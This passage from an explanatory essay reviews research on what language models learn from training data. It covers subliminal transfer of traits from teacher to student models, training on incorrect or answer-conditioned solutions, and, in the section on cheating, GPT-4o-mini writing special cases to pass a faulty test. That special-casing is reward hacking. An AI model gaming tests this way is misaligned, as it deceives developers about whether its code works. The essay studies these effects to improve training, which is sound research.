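The effect also depended on the wording around the question. Qwen normally runs with a short introduction that gives its name. When that introduction was used in both training and testing, the student named wolves 50.4% of the time, up from a baseline of 8.9%. The same student named wolves 19.9% of the time when the test introduction named ChatGPT instead, and 12.9% of the time with no introduction. When Nief and colleagues switched off the correction only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect disappeared.

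These results make the open-weight experiments look fragile, but "artefact" is a strong word for an effect that a common training method produces. Cloud and colleagues found the most consistent transfer in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the explanation applies to those models.

Later experiments have found that students can pick up more than a teacher's favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on unrelated data from a teacher with that skill, though the students never matched their teachers. The best single-direction adjustment to the model's activity reached only 48.8%, so one direction does not seem to account for every kind of transfer.

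*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass to a student through a judge's scores alone, although this worked only for some pairs of traits and some students.

Student models may learn something closer to an association than to an opinion from their teachers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that 53 of 56 students trained on numbers came to represent unrelated images as more similar to the teacher's trait, whether the teacher loved, hated or only thought about the thing. The students' written answers, however, did vary with the teacher's attitude. Students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it.

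### Cheating learned from honest answers

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems, each with a set of tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only if it cheated by writing a special case for the wrong one.

When instructed to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, the model cheated 28% of the time. The experimenters sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones, 146 in total. They trained one copy of the model on these answers with the original instruction included, and a second copy with the instruction removed from the training examples, a change they call re-contextualisation.

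The first copy cheated less than before, as expected. The second cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind, even though every answer it had trained on was honest.

The reasoning that preceded the answers may explain the result. Half of the retained examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Suppose that without the instruction a model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of cases and cheats in half of those, so it cheats 5% of the time. With the instruction, it thinks about the tests in 50% of cases and again cheats in half of those. After the filter removes the cheating, a third of the remaining examples still mention the tests. If a student learns from them to think about the tests a third of the time, and still cheats in half of those cases, it cheats 17% of the time.

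GPT-4o cheated more after training on the 146 retained examples, although a model that copied them perfectly would never cheat. This increase depends on the student learning to think about the tests more readily than it learns not to cheat. A model that already thinks about the tests most of the time mainly has to learn not to cheat. This fits the results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which began with high cheating rates and cheated less after training on the same examples.

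For every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Because the effect also appeared in models other than GPT-4o-mini, which produced the examples, Azarbal and colleagues conclude that it is not purely subliminal, although a subliminal part may explain why it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

Readers of the post raised several other explanations, including that the automatic judge might have missed some cheating. It did miss two or three cases, which the experimenters found by hand and removed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

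Another possibility is that the filter removed the problems where cheating came naturally, leaving those where the model talked about cheating for no purpose. Sampling ten answers per problem makes this less likely, because even a problem on which the model cheats 90% of the time yields at least one honest answer in 65% of batches of ten. As a next test, several readers proposed training on the code without the reasoning, which the experimenters had not done. If the cheating disappeared, the visible reasoning would be the cause, and a filter applied to the reasoning could catch much of it.

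Filtering out bad outcomes can work better for a pessimistic controller than for ordinary fine-tuning. For example, if someone removes every step over the edge from the stairwell robot's log, a pessimistic controller trained on the rest avoids that step because the log no longer contains it. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such rule, so behaviour on new inputs depends on how the network generalises, as in the spelling example among questions with many correct answers.

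### Solutions with wrong final answers

Generalisation can also help the developer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on long written solutions by another model, QwQ. They then repeated the training with about 4,600 solutions that all ended in a wrong answer, and with deliberately damaged versions of the correct ones. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

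| Training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Reasoning steps fully shuffled | 56.1% |
| Reasoning steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5% |
| Steps inserted at the highest rate | 44.5% |

Training on wrong solutions instead of correct ones reduced the gain by 3.2 points, or a third. Most of that difference comes from one benchmark, the 2024 AIME competition, where it amounts to three problems out of 30. It is therefore unclear whether correct answers matter a little or hardly at all.

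A larger comparison found a smaller loss in accuracy from training on incorrect solutions. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had a four-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, then sorted them into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones. Across several Qwen and Llama models, those trained on the incorrect set reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct set, and 94.7% of their improvement over the original models. The incorrect solutions presumably came more often from the harder problems, and training on harder problems might have made up for some of the errors.

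Yu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on incorrect solutions. Its accuracy on the training problems rose by 21.5 points, to 34.6%, even though a perfect copy of those solutions would get every problem wrong. A model trained on correct solutions reached 36.4%.

Training on incorrect solutions can improve a model when most of the steps in them are correct. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, so that it solves 12% of problems. In an incorrect solution with one bad step, the other 19 steps, or 95%, are right. A student that learns to get steps right at that rate will solve 36% of problems. To do so, it must learn the general quality of the steps and not the particular mistake in each solution.

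Yu and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to problem-solving habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and completing a derivation, which the models apply to facts they already know. As evidence, they report that models improved on new benchmarks even after training only on problems they could already solve.

### Which errors do harm

The table from Li, Cao and colleagues suggests that damaging the sequence of steps in a solution does more harm than including a wrong number, unless too many numbers are wrong. Training on solutions in which every digit was random nearly destroyed the model's ability to answer, because it could not learn from them how numbers relate.

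Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, varied the amount of bad reasoning in the training data. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small model, on solutions to competition problems and tested it on 500 other problems. It scored 23% after training on a larger Gemma model's correct solutions and 19% after training on that model's ordinary wrong ones. The researchers then asked the larger model for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them into the correct set. Accuracy fell to 18% when a quarter of the set was flawed, 14% when half was, and 8% when all of it was. Before this training, the model scored 12%, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse.

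The errors in ordinary wrong solutions are much milder. Chandra and colleagues read ten such solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with correct answers, four had fundamental flaws, including one that counted some cases twice and reached the right total by accident. Checking the final answer is therefore only a rough test of a solution's reasoning. How much that matters depends on the task. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach an exact target, the same small model scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

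Training on correct solutions written by people gave 17% accuracy on the competition problems, lower than training on either kind of machine-written solution. Chandra and colleagues suggest that human writing is unfamiliar to the model. Training on a larger model's paraphrases of the human solutions raised accuracy to 20% for the small model and from 30% to 37% for a nine-billion-parameter one. Familiarity is not enough by itself, though, since the fully flawed solutions were as easy for the model to predict as the correct machine-written ones and harmed accuracy the most.

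### Correct solutions that make a model worse

When a model fails to solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. The resulting solution passes a correctness filter because the model was given the answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, using Qwen3-8B and 935 mathematics problems. The model wrote one set of solutions without the answers and another with the answers provided. They kept only the correct solutions and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

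On a standard mathematics benchmark, the first copy scored 95.1%, almost the same as the original model, and the second scored 78.9%. On harder AIME problems, they scored 71.7% and 44.4%. The second copy showed no such loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Shortening the first set of solutions to match the length of the second made no difference, so length does not explain the gap.

A model that is shown the answer tends to state it early and then justify it, and a student that copies this has no answer to start from on a new problem. Most of the harm came from instructing the model to argue towards the answer. With an instruction to derive the answer before stating it, the score recovered to 90.7%, even though the answer was still visible.

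Training uses only the text, so how a solution was produced can matter only if it leaves traces in the text. To measure one such trace, Lee and colleagues split the solutions according to whether the answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning. Training on solutions with early answers gave 64.2%, and training on the rest gave 86.2%. Filtering out the early-answer solutions would therefore undo part of the damage. But the rest still did worse than solutions written without seeing the answer, so they also contained other harmful traces.

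When nobody knows which trace to look for, records of where the text came from can substitute for a better filter. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* recommends tracking the origin of data and testing the model that generated them for unwanted traits. These checks would catch a teacher with such traits in its weights, but would have missed the problem in the programming and mathematics experiments, where an ordinary model wrote the harmful data because of its prompt. The records would therefore have to include the prompt as well.
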